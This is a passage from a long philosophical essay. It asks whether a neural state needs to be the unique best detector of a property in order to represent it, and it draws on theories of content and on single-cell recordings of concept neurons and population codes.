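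Beaks and feathers go together because birds, through their shared ancestry, have both. Ryder calls birds the source of the correlation, and holds that a cell represents whatever source explains why its dendrites have come to match. The relation between the inputs can be more complicated. An American quarter is round and silvery and shows either a bird or George Washington. One dendrite could learn to respond to "bird or Washington, but not both" and the other to "round and silvery", and the cell would then represent quarters.

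This allows for error. Suppose a cell is gradually tuning to cats when a dog activates it. Three of its dendrites match, but two don't, and one of those two changes its connections and becomes worse at detecting cats. Later encounters with cats correct the change. The dog affected the cell, but cats explain its success in matching, so the cell represents cats and misrepresented the dog. If both animals explained its success, it would represent both, and Ryder would call it equivocal.

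The theory also handles some cases that were problems for rankings of causes. Good light may help a cell detect cats, but it doesn't explain why whiskers go with tails, so the cell doesn't represent cats-in-good-light. The disjunction "beak or feathers" doesn't explain why beaks go with feathers either. And if the MAMMAL population learned from signs that all mammals share, such as fur and milk, the source of those signs would be mammals in general, even though dogs activate the population most reliably. These answers depend on a sound account of what explains a correlation, since dogs also explain some of the encounters with fur and milk.

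The cortex may not learn this way. In the 2004 comment on an earlier paper of Ryder's, Usher calls SINBAD a useful illustration of how a brain could develop detectors for kinds of thing, but doubts some of the details. For a cell's dendrites to share the output equally, each would need information about how many others there are, and that number can change. The model may also be able to find patterns that are too complex for people and animals to learn, in which case it isn't a good model of how they learn.

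Usher mainly objects to the role Ryder gives evolution. In Ryder's view, natural selection gave the cortex the general function of modelling sources of correlation, and each cell's learning history determines which source it represents. Usher replies that a cell that came to represent one kind could, with different initial connections, have come to represent another and been just as useful for prediction, so its usefulness doesn't explain why it represents the first kind. Usher would instead determine what the cell represents by its present mutual information with each kind.

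Ryder's 2006 paper gives a possible answer, though not as a reply to Usher. Suppose a machine makes a mould of any object put into it and uses the mould to produce a small model. If an aeroplane goes in, the machine makes a model of that aeroplane, though it could equally have made a model of something else. If a rock also falls in by the wrong door and leaves a lump, the machine produces a faulty model of the aeroplane, not a model of the rock. Both objects shaped the model, so we can't tell from its history alone which one it represents. We also need to know how the machine is supposed to work. Similarly, both cats and a dog shaped the cell, and the cell's function explains why it represents only the cats.

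The two theories differ most clearly over a being with no history. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, creates an exact copy of a living person. Usher thinks the copy's states would have content because they respond to the world as the original person's do. On Ryder's theory they would have none, at least at first, and Ryder counts such cases among the standard problems for any theory that relies on functions. The two theories agree more often about ordinary brains. Usher thinks a theory based on history should imply that the retrained cells in Freedman's monkeys still represent cats, but Ryder allows a cell's content to change once a different source explains its success.

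### Whether the input detectors also represent

If several detectors together fix the content of a further state, the detectors might have no content of their own. Lloyd seems to take this view of Squint's sensors, since a Squint with only one sensor would carry information without representing anything. But Lloyd's three conditions are only sufficient for representation, so a sensor that fails them might still represent something.

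In a brain, the inputs to one detector are often the outputs of others, and Lloyd allows the same process to repeat at each stage. Suppose two AND-gates each take signals from their own pair of sensors, all four sensors are aimed at the same region, and both gates feed a third. All three gates could then represent a light in that region. The first two keep their content when they feed the third, and they can both represent the same thing.

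Most inputs to a SINBAD cell come from other SINBAD cells, which have contents of their own. A cell that represents cats may receive signals from cells that represent fur and mice. Cells can also share a content, and Ryder expects them to work in populations whose members all correspond to the same source. The human cortex has enough cells for this. It has between 11 and 25 billion pyramidal cells, and a good adult vocabulary is about 50,000 words, so there are at least 220,000 cells for each word. Ryder mentions a mechanism that stops too many cells from tuning to the same source, but it affects what cells learn and doesn't prevent two cells with the same source from both representing it.

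Dretske's argument applies separately to the networks for sight and sound. He says the different routes to a state can lie within a single sense if that sense uses several signs of the same thing. The visual network can follow an object's path from many different patterns on the retina, so it may represent the path without help from hearing. The auditory network may do the same with different sounds. If either network relied on a single cue, its content would be unsettled, but not because the other network also detects the path.

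## Accounts that replace uniqueness with function or use

Without the best-detector condition, MAMMAL again represents dogs, and nothing determines which combinations of cells are representations. Another family of theories addresses both problems by appealing to what a state is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because only pumping explains why animals have hearts. If a state's function is to detect dogs, it can fail to do so, as a heart can fail to pump, and such a failure is an error.

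### Dretske: recruitment by reward

Dretske's 1981 theory relied on a teacher, but his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* relies on reward. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. Some state in its brain already indicates the light, but at first that state has no effect on its paws. When the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, food arrives, and the connection between the state and the movement grows stronger. According to Dretske, learning has now recruited the state to control the movement because of what the state indicates. This gives the state the function of indicating the light, and so, on his account, the state represents the light. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) quotes Dretske at length.

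Lockery and Stich explain this "because" with a friend's garage door that opens on hot days. The heat bends a strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat is wired to the garage door and not to the furnace. A structuring cause explains the wiring, and here it may be that the friend found that opening the door cools the house. In the rat, the state's connection with the light is a structuring cause, because it explains why the state now moves the paw.

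Suppose the rat has two detectors, A and B, which both fire at 90% of flashes and at nothing else, but only A has a connection to the movement that reward can strengthen. On Dretske's theory, A represents the light after training, while B merely indicates it. Under the best-detector condition, neither would represent the light, since P(light|A) and P(light|B) are both 1. Dretske's theory doesn't compare the detectors, so if A later began to misfire in the dark, it would still represent the light, even though B would be the better sign of it. Destroying B wouldn't change A's content either, so the theory avoids Cao's complaint that irrelevant changes elsewhere in the brain can give or remove content.

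Lockery and Stich write that learning can select an internal state, C, because "only one C has the right indicator role". This is true in their diagrams, where each state indicates a different stimulus, but they also say that lots of states in the rat probably indicate the light. If A and B are two such states, what A indicates can't explain why learning recruited A rather than B. Dretske's account doesn't require uniqueness, though, because it needs only the contrast between A and states that indicate something else. Similarly, if a firm needs a French speaker and two apply, it may hire one of them because she speaks French, even though her French doesn't explain why it chose her over the other applicant.

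Learning may well recruit both detectors if both can affect the movement. The sea slug *Aplysia* has more than 20 sensory neurons that make it withdraw its gill when its siphon, a fleshy spout, is touched. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron's connection to the motor neuron grows stronger, while the connection of an unpaired neuron does not. Because the change happens at each neuron's own connection, two neurons that sensed the same patch of skin would presumably both have their connections strengthened, and both would represent a touch there.

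Other learning rules make detectors compete. Under one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, the connection strengths of all the active detectors add up to a prediction of the reward, and each of those connections then changes by

learning rate × (reward − total prediction)

Suppose a reward of 1 follows every flash. If A and B always fire together and start at 0, each connection ends at 0.5, so learning recruits both. If A learns first, its connection reaches 1 and no error remains, so a connection from B that forms later stays at 0 as long as the two detectors always fire together. If each instead independently misses 10% of flashes, B fires alone at 9% of them, and each time the unpredicted reward strengthens its connection. Both connections then settle at about 0.53, whichever detector learned first.

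### Neander, Millikan and Shea

Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan hold that functions can come from natural selection as well as learning. On their view, a part's function is what earlier parts of the same type did that led selection to keep them. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga gives the example of salivary glands, whose function is to secrete saliva.

Neander starts from the mechanism that produces a state. According to Martinez's review of her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, she holds that a sensory or perceptual state represents C if and only if the system has the function of producing that state in response to Cs, in virtue of their being C. For example, certain cells in a toad's midbrain respond to small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are usually insects. The cells are sensitive to size, darkness and movement, not to whether the thing is an insect or food,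 so on Neander's theory they represent something small, dark and moving.

On Millikan's account, a state's content depends on its consumer, the part of the system that takes the state as input. The content is the condition that the simplest full explanation of the consumer's past successes must include. Artiga applies this to dragonflies, which have neurons that stay silent until a small target moves across the right part of the visual field in a certain direction. These neurons steer the dragonfly, which catches its prey in about 95% of attempts. If its only prey were mosquitoes, the steering would have succeeded in the past because a mosquito was there, so the neurons would represent a mosquito. They would not represent the pattern of light on the retina, because a dragonfly gets no food from a pattern of light.

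Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* starts from the tasks that a whole system performs. A task function is an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has helped to stabilise. An internal state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. The word "directly" excludes the retinal pattern, because the state's correlation with the pattern helps only to the extent that the pattern correlates with prey. Shea calls his theory varitel semantics. *A Critique of Varitel Semantics* (2021) rejects its general strategy but grants that Shea repairs weaknesses in the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan.

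Suppose an animal has two duplicate dog detectors, and both feed a circuit that makes it hide. On Neander's theory, both detectors represent dogs if selection shaped each to respond to dogs. On Millikan's theory, they do because hiding has succeeded when a dog was there, whichever detector prompted it. On Shea's theory, they do because each detector's correlation with dogs helps explain how the animal avoids being eaten. The theories differ about what a detector represents, but none of them requires comparing it with other detectors.

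These theories can also give MAMMAL the right content. Suppose the only consumer of MAMMAL makes the animal hide, and hiding helped its ancestors because mammals of many kinds attacked them. On Millikan's theory, MAMMAL then represents mammals. These theories also allow for frequent false alarms. Most of the vulnerable animal's alarms are false, but its alarm state represents predators because running away helped only when a predator was there.

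Consumers also help determine which combinations of cells count as signals. If the hiding circuit responds when either DOG or DOG2 fires, each population is a signal to it, but if it responds only when both fire, only their joint firing is a signal. The joint firing of ten populations may be an excellent sign of a dog, but it represents nothing if no part of the brain responds to it.

### Carrying information, being usable and being used

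*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, in a format that later stages could use, or both. At Level 3, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. The paper doesn't rank the levels, because each suits different research.

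The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, but a simple decoder can't extract it, so by that standard it is not yet usable. Several later areas may hold the same information in a usable form without the animal relying on all of them. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone judging the average direction of a field of moving dots. Many states in the person's brain indicate the direction of some dot or cluster, but perhaps only a few influence the judgement. Intervening in one motion-sensitive area of a monkey's brain can change the monkey's decisions in such tasks, which is evidence that the monkey uses that area.

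Level 1 does not require uniqueness, since any number of states can carry the same information. At Level 2, a duplicate might count as wasteful, because some theories of efficient coding favour states that carry only the necessary information. That would make the code less efficient, but it could still represent. Only Level 3 might leave a single state, as with the rat's detector A when B has no route to the paw. That would be due to how this rat's brain works, since a second rat might use both detectors, and both would then represent the light.

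### Backups, idle twins and shared detectors

Suppose B is a backup that would take over if A failed, but A has never failed. On Dretske's theory, B represents nothing, because no reward has ever recruited it. On the other theories, B can represent dogs if earlier backups of the same type took over and helped. Millikan compares such cases to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though hardly any do. But if B first appeared by accident in this animal, it has no history of earlier backups that helped.

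This is awkward when A fails. B fires in response to a dog and the animal hides, as it should, yet on Dretske's theory nothing in its brain represented the dog. Dretske could accept this and say that B begins to represent dogs once its success helps explain why it stays in control. B would then gain content by doing a new job, whereas under the best-detector condition it could gain content merely because another detector failed. Baker and colleagues recognise a similar limit at Level 3. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound, without understanding it, has stored something that may later help them learn the language but doesn't yet guide their replies. Baker and colleagues recommend a Level 2 approach for such cases, which would also suit an unused backup.

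Suppose two of an animal's internal states, A and B, always fire together, and either is enough to make the animal hide. Silencing only one changes nothing, but silencing both stops the animal from hiding. If a state counted as used only when silencing it alone changed the animal's behavior, the animal would be using neither, which can't be right. A better test is whether A makes a difference while B is silent. The same problem affects ablation experiments on artificial networks.

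It is harder to explain how a twin like this gets its function. If A never failed in the animal's ancestors, those without B would have done just as well, so natural selection would not have favoured keeping B. B's function must come from occasions when A did fail, or from a benefit of having many such cells. Selection can favour a large population of detectors without favouring any particular cell in it. Detectors that sometimes miss a dog avoid the problem. If A and B each miss 10% of dogs independently, the animal hides from 99% of dogs with both detectors and 90% with only one, so each adds 9% of dogs.

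One detector can also have two consumers. For example, an animal might have a state that responds to rustling grass. When the animal is hungry, one circuit uses the state to pounce on mice, and when it has young, another uses it to freeze in case there is a snake. On Millikan's theory, the state represents a mouse to the first circuit and a snake to the second, so it misrepresents to the second circuit if a mouse rustles the grass while the animal has young. On Neander's theory, the state may represent only rustling grass, in which case it is accurate for both circuits. On Dretske's theory, the state has two contents if learning recruited it twice for different reasons. It probably has two on Shea's theory as well, since the two tasks depend on different correlations.

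Baker and colleagues accept that one state can have several contents, because they define the user as whatever process the state feeds into, and a state can feed into several. To a baby, its distress may represent only discomfort, but in the larger system of baby and parent it represents a need for help. This may look like a failure by the standards of earlier causal theorists, who tried to give each vehicle a single content, but it seems reasonable as long as the state has a definite content for each user.

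### Indeterminate functions

Critics say that a single consumer often leaves open what a state has the function of indicating. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, describes a rat in a box where one switch both turns on the light and connects the bar to the food dispenser. The rat's state indicates that the light is on, that the switch is closed, that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, and that pressing it will produce food. Stich sees no way to tell which of these the state has the function of indicating. The same problem arises outside the laboratory. Fido, a dog whose owner fumbles with the door lock and beats him when drunk, learns to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's state could have the function of indicating the sound, the drunkenness or the coming beating.

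Dretske's account also has trouble with misrepresentation. Birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul also avoid viceroys, which look similar but are harmless. Some monarchs are harmless too. Lockery and Stich argue that, by Dretske's own reasoning, the bird's state should represent only foul-tasting monarchs, since only they explain the learning. By the same reasoning, if a rat got food at only some flashes, its state would represent only the rewarded flashes, even though the rat can't tell them apart and keeps pressing at all of them. If the bird's state instead represents everything that triggers it, including viceroys, it never misrepresents anything.

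Artiga divides the problem into the distality problem, which Artiga thinks Millikan's appeal to consumers solves, and the problem of which of a thing's several properties is represented. The mosquito was small, nutritious and free of poison, and all of these properties help explain why catching it benefited the dragonfly. Artiga doubts that any general account of explanation can be used to choose among them. Saying that the state represents all of them at once doesn't help, because no scientist would describe the dragonfly as representing a small, nutritious, unpoisoned, fitness-enhancing mosquito.

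Neander argues that a toad's cells represent a bug's size and movement rather than its nutritional value, because they respond to the first two and not to the third. Martinez replies that this answer can be no more definite than our judgements about causes, and that in some contexts it is natural to say that the toad's visual system responds to bugs. To decide whether the cells represent a bug's visible features or the light they reflect, Neander adds that cells represent the more distant item if their function is to respond to it *by* responding to the nearer one. Martinez suspects that this conflicts with her emphasis on what the cells can discriminate. If the bug affects the cells only through the light, a theorem of information theory guarantees that they carry at least as much information about the light as about the bug.

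These objections are serious, but they don't depend on how many detectors there are. If the same foul meals also recruited a duplicate of the bird's state, the duplicate would represent whatever the original does.

### Whether a detector is only a relay

The philosopher William Ramsey doubts that detectors represent anything, even if they have functions. The magnetic particles that some bacteria use to detect north also lead them down, away from oxygen-rich water that would kill them. Dretske takes the particles to represent the direction of oxygen-free water. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, quotes Ramsey's reply that the bacterium doesn't use the particles to discover anything. In Ramsey's view, the particles are a link in a causal chain between the water and the swimming, like a firing pin between a trigger and a bullet, and the chain would work the same way whether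 or not anyone described it in terms of information.

Rupert answers that this reasoning would eliminate most of science. Electrostatic forces help to explain how cells copy DNA, and they also operate almost everywhere else, but this doesn't make nucleic acids an illegitimate concept in biology. On this view, a common ingredient matters because of what it does in a particular kind of system. For Rupert, a detector becomes a mental representation when it belongs to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, helps to direct behaviour towards the thing it detects, and does so through distinctively cognitive processes such as learning from errors. The edge detectors in a person's visual cortex help the person see a table, and the person may then put down a coffee cup or barricade a door, a range of uses that a simple relay lacks.

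This reply works well for visual cortex, but anyone who makes it concedes something about the bacterium. Rupert says that a mental representation needs much more than an acquired function, so recruitment alone would not be enough. Other philosophers, as *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes, hold that a state represents only if the behaviour it guides doesn't depend on one specific stimulus. Ramsey's own standard may be too demanding. Facchin argues that even structural representations, which many philosophers think are best able to meet it, fail because some simple receptors fit the same description.

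Salay goes further than Ramsey and argues that no neuron can be a detector. Being a detector, like being a worker ant, depends on a role in a larger system, and an ant without a colony is not a worker. Salay is right about this dependence, and Dretske, Millikan and Shea all agree that a cell needs a larger system to represent anything. But an ant in a colony is a worker, and a colony can have many workers, so the analogy allows neurons in a larger system to be detectors and doesn't limit the system to one.

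### Buckner: content from the likely future

Theories that rely on history face awkward cases besides the copy that lightning makes in a swamp. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, whether B represents the light could depend on whether A was trained before B's connection formed, even if B later became just as strongly connected by accident. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sees another difficulty in Dretske's reliance on the past. If a detector has to be perfect while the animal is learning, the theory can't account for the mistakes that are common then. If the detector can be imperfect, it indicates a fly, prey and a dark moving speck to different degrees, and reward doesn't determine which one it represents.

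Buckner proposes instead that a representation's content is whatever it would probably come to indicate better if learning from error revised it. The proposal applies to animals that predict what they will sense next and correct themselves when they are wrong. For example, a three-year-old sees her first tiger and calls it a big kitty. She has never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities don't explain why this is a mistake. But she expects the things she calls kitties to behave like cats, and as those expectations fail, she will probably learn to exclude tigers. Her representation therefore already means cat. A frog that would never learn to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind, although it may have a simpler kind.

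Buckner argues that the account is not circular, because the child can correct her representation without already knowing what it means. She only has to notice failed predictions. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and its silence is evidence of a mistake even if nothing in the brain specifies what the final category will be. A more serious worry is that the account makes meaning depend on the surroundings instead of the past. If the child moved to a place with many lynxes and no domestic cats, her likely corrections would change, and it seems that the meaning of her representation would change too, even before she had learned anything there.

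The account places no limit on how many representations can be heading towards the same property. But Buckner also describes a process, *redundancy compression*, that tends to reduce their number. In the model of the hippocampus that Buckner uses, a network has to predict its inputs through a layer with fewer units than inputs, so it merges representations that predict the same outcomes. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) may have seen this in ravens, which hide food and steal from one another. The ravens first learned to spy on an experimenter's hiding places through a peephole. Later, when a peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven, they hid their own food as carefully as if a rival were in plain view. Buckner suggests that they had merged their representations of watching in the open and watching through a hole, and so applied what they knew about one to the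 other.

A brain that learns this way may often replace two representations with one, because keeping both takes more resources. Buckner's other example is Oedipus, who has one representation of Jocasta and another of his mother, and merges them when he discovers that Jocasta is his mother. Merging them corrects his view of the world only because both representations were already about the same woman.

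## Whether brains have one detector for each property

Recordings from single cells show that brains don't merge every pair of representations that carry the same information. Even cells that respond to one person and almost nothing else seem to have a great many duplicates. If brains did merge duplicates, each property would have only one detector, and the best-detector condition would do little harm.

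### Tuning curves and population codes

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex of cats that fire when a line or edge at a certain angle appears in a certain place. Each cell fires most strongly at its preferred orientation and less strongly at nearby ones. A cell's tuning curve is a graph of its firing rate against orientation. Because these curves are broad, one cell responds to many orientations and one edge drives many cells. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) describes graded responses like these as ubiquitous in the neocortex, particularly in visual areas.

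A broadly tuned cell is a poor guide to orientation, but several together can be a very good one. Suppose four cells cover the same small patch of the visual field and prefer edges at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. A cell that prefers orientation φ responds to an edge at orientation θ with

rate = c × [20 + 20 cos 2(θ − φ)]

spikes per second, where c is the edge's contrast, from 0 to 1. (The formula doubles the angle because an edge turned through 180° has the same orientation as before.) Four edges then produce these rates:

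| Edge | 0° cell | 45° cell | 90° cell | 135° cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20°, full contrast | 35.3 | 32.9 | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 160°, full contrast | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 32.9 |
| 20°, half contrast | 17.7 | 16.4 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 48°, full contrast | 17.9 | 39.9 | 22.1 | 0.1 |

The 0° cell's rate doesn't distinguish the first edge from the second and barely distinguishes the third from the fourth, but the rates of the whole group distinguish both pairs. For the first edge, the 0° cell's rate minus the 90° cell's is 30.6, and the 45° cell's minus the 135° cell's is 25.7. The second difference divided by the first is 0.84, which is the tangent of 40°. Twice the edge's angle is therefore 40°, so the edge is at 20°. Halving the contrast halves both differences, so their ratio stays the same. For the edge at 160°, the second difference is negative, so twice the angle is −40° and the edge is at −20°,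 which is the same orientation as 160°.

This is a population code. Real cells also fire irregularly, so it is useful for a brain to have many cells with the same tuning. If the noise in each cell is independent, averaging the responses of 100 cells makes the error ten times smaller. The improvement is smaller if the cells share some of their noise.

No cell in this group is the sole detector of any orientation, and none fires for only one orientation. Among edges of equal contrast, each cell does have a best cause, its preferred orientation. The best-detector condition is harder to meet because the cortex has many cells with closely spaced preferences. Cells that prefer 19°, 20° and 21° are almost equally good signs of an edge at 20°. Which cell is most useful also depends on the task. The firing rate of the cell that prefers 20° doesn't distinguish an edge at 18° from one at 22°, because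 it is the same for both, but a cell that prefers 65° fires at 18.6 for the first and 21.4 for the second.

If the whole group were treated as one vehicle, this patch of cortex would have a single detector, but the brain would still have more than one. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (2016) points out that a red square sets off patterns of activity in the retinas, the visual cortex and the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, each with different effects. The paper concludes that the brain's representations are "massively multiple both in series and in parallel".

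If only the stage with the most information about faces could represent them, the face-selective areas of the cortex could at best tie with the retina. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that says information about a stimulus can't increase along a causal chain. The full pattern on the retina therefore carries at least as much information about which object is in view as any later visual area that depends on it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* notes that sophisticated models can already decode an object's category from early visual areas. The advantage of cells in later areas is that they respond more specifically to the category and less to details such as the object's orientation.

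### Cells that respond to one person

The best candidates for dedicated detectors are in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes there for a week or two to find out where a patient's epileptic seizures begin, and fine wires at the tips can record single cells. While the electrodes are in place, researchers show the patient pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. If a cell responds to one picture, they test it with other pictures of the same thing and with the thing's name.

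A cell in one patient's hippocampus responded to seven different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 other pictures. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another cell that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name, whether written or spoken. Fewer cells respond to both pictures and names than to pictures alone. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 units each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the matching written name. Researchers call such cells concept cells.

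Most of these cells seem to fire in response to more than one thing. The Winfrey cell also fired, less strongly, at Whoopi Goldberg. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow, her *Friends* co-star, but not to a picture of Aniston beside Brad Pitt. *A theory of the brain* mentions a cell that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower. Even a very selective cell can fall well short of Dretske's probability of 1. One hippocampal cell, described in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, responded strongly to a picture of Stonehenge, but only 45% of its spikes in the session were responses to that picture.

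Some responses to the extra causes may not be errors. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, recorded 61 concept cells while patients compared pictures. Of these, 33 also fired after a delay at pictures of other things, but only when the task required a comparison with the cell's preferred concept. Someone who compares another face with Aniston's presumably has to think of Aniston, so the firing of an Aniston cell is probably not a mistake. A sole-cause condition would have to exclude such thoughts as causes, much as Dretske excludes people who tamper with a voltmeter.

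Researchers also disagree about why different things can make the same cell fire. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, show a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not to Sylvester Stallone. They attribute such pairs to associations the patient has learned. A rival study attributes some of these responses to shared visual features in the pictures. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the rival study showed each picture only once and used a weak standard for counting a response, and that the cells fired after about 438 milliseconds, too late to be part of visual perception.

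### How many cells respond to one concept

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated how many cells share a concept. They used recordings of 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. A unit counted as responding if it fired at least twice between 0.3 and 1 second after a picture appeared and its activity was more than five standard deviations above its usual level. On average, about 8 units in a session responded to at least one picture.

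They estimated *a*, the fraction of stimuli to which a cell responds. If *a* is the same for every cell, it is also the fraction of cells that respond to a typical stimulus. They initially treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, used Bayes' rule to update on each session's results, and averaged the resulting curves. The mean was 0.54%, and the most probable value was 0.23%.

The medial temporal lobes contain roughly a billion neurons, so if 0.54% of them respond to a typical stimulus, that is about 5 million cells. At 0.23%, it is a little over 2 million. An adult can recognise perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 different objects, so if each cell responds to 0.54% of them, it responds to about 50 to 150 objects.

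A sample of 42 cells out of a billion is enough to rule out one cell per concept. If only one cell responded to each picture, the chance of recording any of those cells in an average session would be about 88 × 42 / 1,000,000,000, or 1 in 270,000. But Waydo and colleagues found at least three responsive units in every session.

They also recorded duplicates directly. If each of 42 cells independently has a 0.54% chance of responding to a picture, the chance that two or more respond is

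1 − (1 − *a*)^42 − 42*a*(1 − *a*)^41 ≈ 0.022

so about 2.2% of pictures should drive at least two recorded cells. The average across sessions was 4.1%, although the median was only 1.6%.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Waydo and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds because many cells near an electrode never fire during a session and so go uncounted, and because familiar faces may drive more cells than other stimuli do. But some of the recorded cells that never responded may have a different function, and leaving out half of them raises the mean to 0.9%. The cells might also signal that something is familiar or recent. Each could then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the region is tracking, but a typical stimulus would still drive millions of cells.

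The number of concepts per cell is therefore much less certain than the fact that multiple cells respond to the same thing. Even if the estimate of 5 million cells is a thousand times too high, 5,000 cells respond to a typical stimulus. The best-detector condition would allow at most one of those cells to represent the stimulus, and none if some combination of them indicated it better.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

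A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one specific, meaningful thing, such as a person's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the name to a story that Jerry Lettvin told students at MIT in the late 1960s. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds and destroys all the cells that respond to a patient's mother. The patient still remembers a red dress moving around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

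In the story, there are about 18,000 mother cells. Gross's definition also allows many cells that respond identically to the same grandmother, and he adds that losing one or two might not matter. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, who seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, expected duplicates too. So the hypothesis never required a single cell for each object. In 1890, William James imagined something closer to one all-important cell, a "pontifical" cell to which a person's whole consciousness is attached.

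The grandmother cell hypothesis limits how many things one cell represents. Bowers's *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* defends a version in which a cell responds most strongly to one familiar person, object or word, and may respond more weakly to similar ones. This version is close to the best-cause condition. On the rival view, each cell helps to represent many things, and only a pattern across many cells identifies one of them.

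Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, argue against Bowers but agree that most theories with dedicated units assume several copies of each unit. Recordings can't easily distinguish these theories from Plaut and McClelland's own view, since both predict that one object drives many cells and that each cell responds at least weakly to several objects. Their example is a computer model of reading that has one unit for each word. The input "blur" strongly activates its own unit but also partly activates the unit for "blue". Each word's detector is unique in this model, so without the unit for "time", the model no longer treats "time" as a word. But modellers use one unit per word for convenience, and a theory of the brain doesn't have to assume that losing a single unit would have this effect.

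Plaut and McClelland also use the estimates from the medial temporal lobe against Bowers's suggestion that the 50 to 150 stimuli that drive a cell might all be of the same person. If each cell responded to just one thing, and that thing made up 0.2% of everything the region represents, the region could represent only 500 things, which is far too few if it covers everyone and everything a person can recognise. A billion cells shared equally among 10,000 to 30,000 things would give each thing 33,000 to 100,000 cells rather than millions. But if the cells represent only a few hundred things at a time, as Waydo and colleagues think possible, 500 is about right.

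Other evidence against grandmother cells is weaker than it looks. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao showed monkeys unfamiliar human faces and found cells that each responded to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", so that about 200 cells together could identify a face. Bowers replies that nobody predicted dedicated cells for strangers. In *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, Bowers, Martin and Gale extend this objection to other studies. The objection is fair, but it isn't evidence that familiar faces have dedicated cells.

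*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* argues that if grandmother cells mattered, some patients with brain damage would have lost the ability to recognise just one face, and no such patient appears in the literature. This would be a good argument against each face having a single cell or a tight cluster of cells. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that neighbouring cells in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. Damage to a tenth of such a region would destroy about a tenth of the cells for each person, and the patient might still recognise all of them. The paper also reports that a network trained to sort trees from other things did just as well after some of its category-specific units were removed. Those units may have done nothing, or other units may have been able to do the same work.

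The researchers who found the Aniston cell reject the label "grandmother cell" in the title of their 2008 paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*. Some information in the hippocampus is spread even more widely. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* analysed 721 neurons from 24 people and found that groups of hippocampal neurons encode broad visual categories together.

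### What neuroscientists require of a representation

Neuroscientists' four criteria (sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality) don't compare a response with others in the same brain, but their exact definitions show how close they come to doing so. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, presented them as four things researchers try to show. The 2026 version calls them conceptual dimensions and doesn't insist that stronger evidence must lie in one particular region of the space they define. If s is the feature of interest, r the neural response and n any other features, the first three are:

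- Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
- Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
- Invariance = 1 − I(n; r|s) / H(r|s)

H is entropy, which measures how much a variable varies, and I is average mutual information. Sensitivity is the share of the feature's variation that the response captures, and specificity is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains. Invariance is 1 if the other features add no information about the response once the feature of interest is fixed.

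Suppose a dog is in view at 20% of moments, and detector A fires at 90% of those moments and no others. A's firing then shares 0.59 bits of information with the presence of a dog. That is 0.81 of the entropy of the dog's presence (A's sensitivity) and 0.86 of the entropy of A's firing (its specificity). If the brain also has a detector B with the same firing probabilities, B gets the same scores and A's don't change.

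A criterion could easily demand uniqueness by holding another neural response fixed, just as researchers already hold rival features fixed, such as contrast in the tests for uncertainty. If A and B miss dogs independently, A adds only 0.12 bits about dogs to what B already provides. If they always fire together, neither adds anything to the other, so this criterion would disqualify both. Pohl and colleagues define n as other features of the experimental situation, so their criteria do not have this result.

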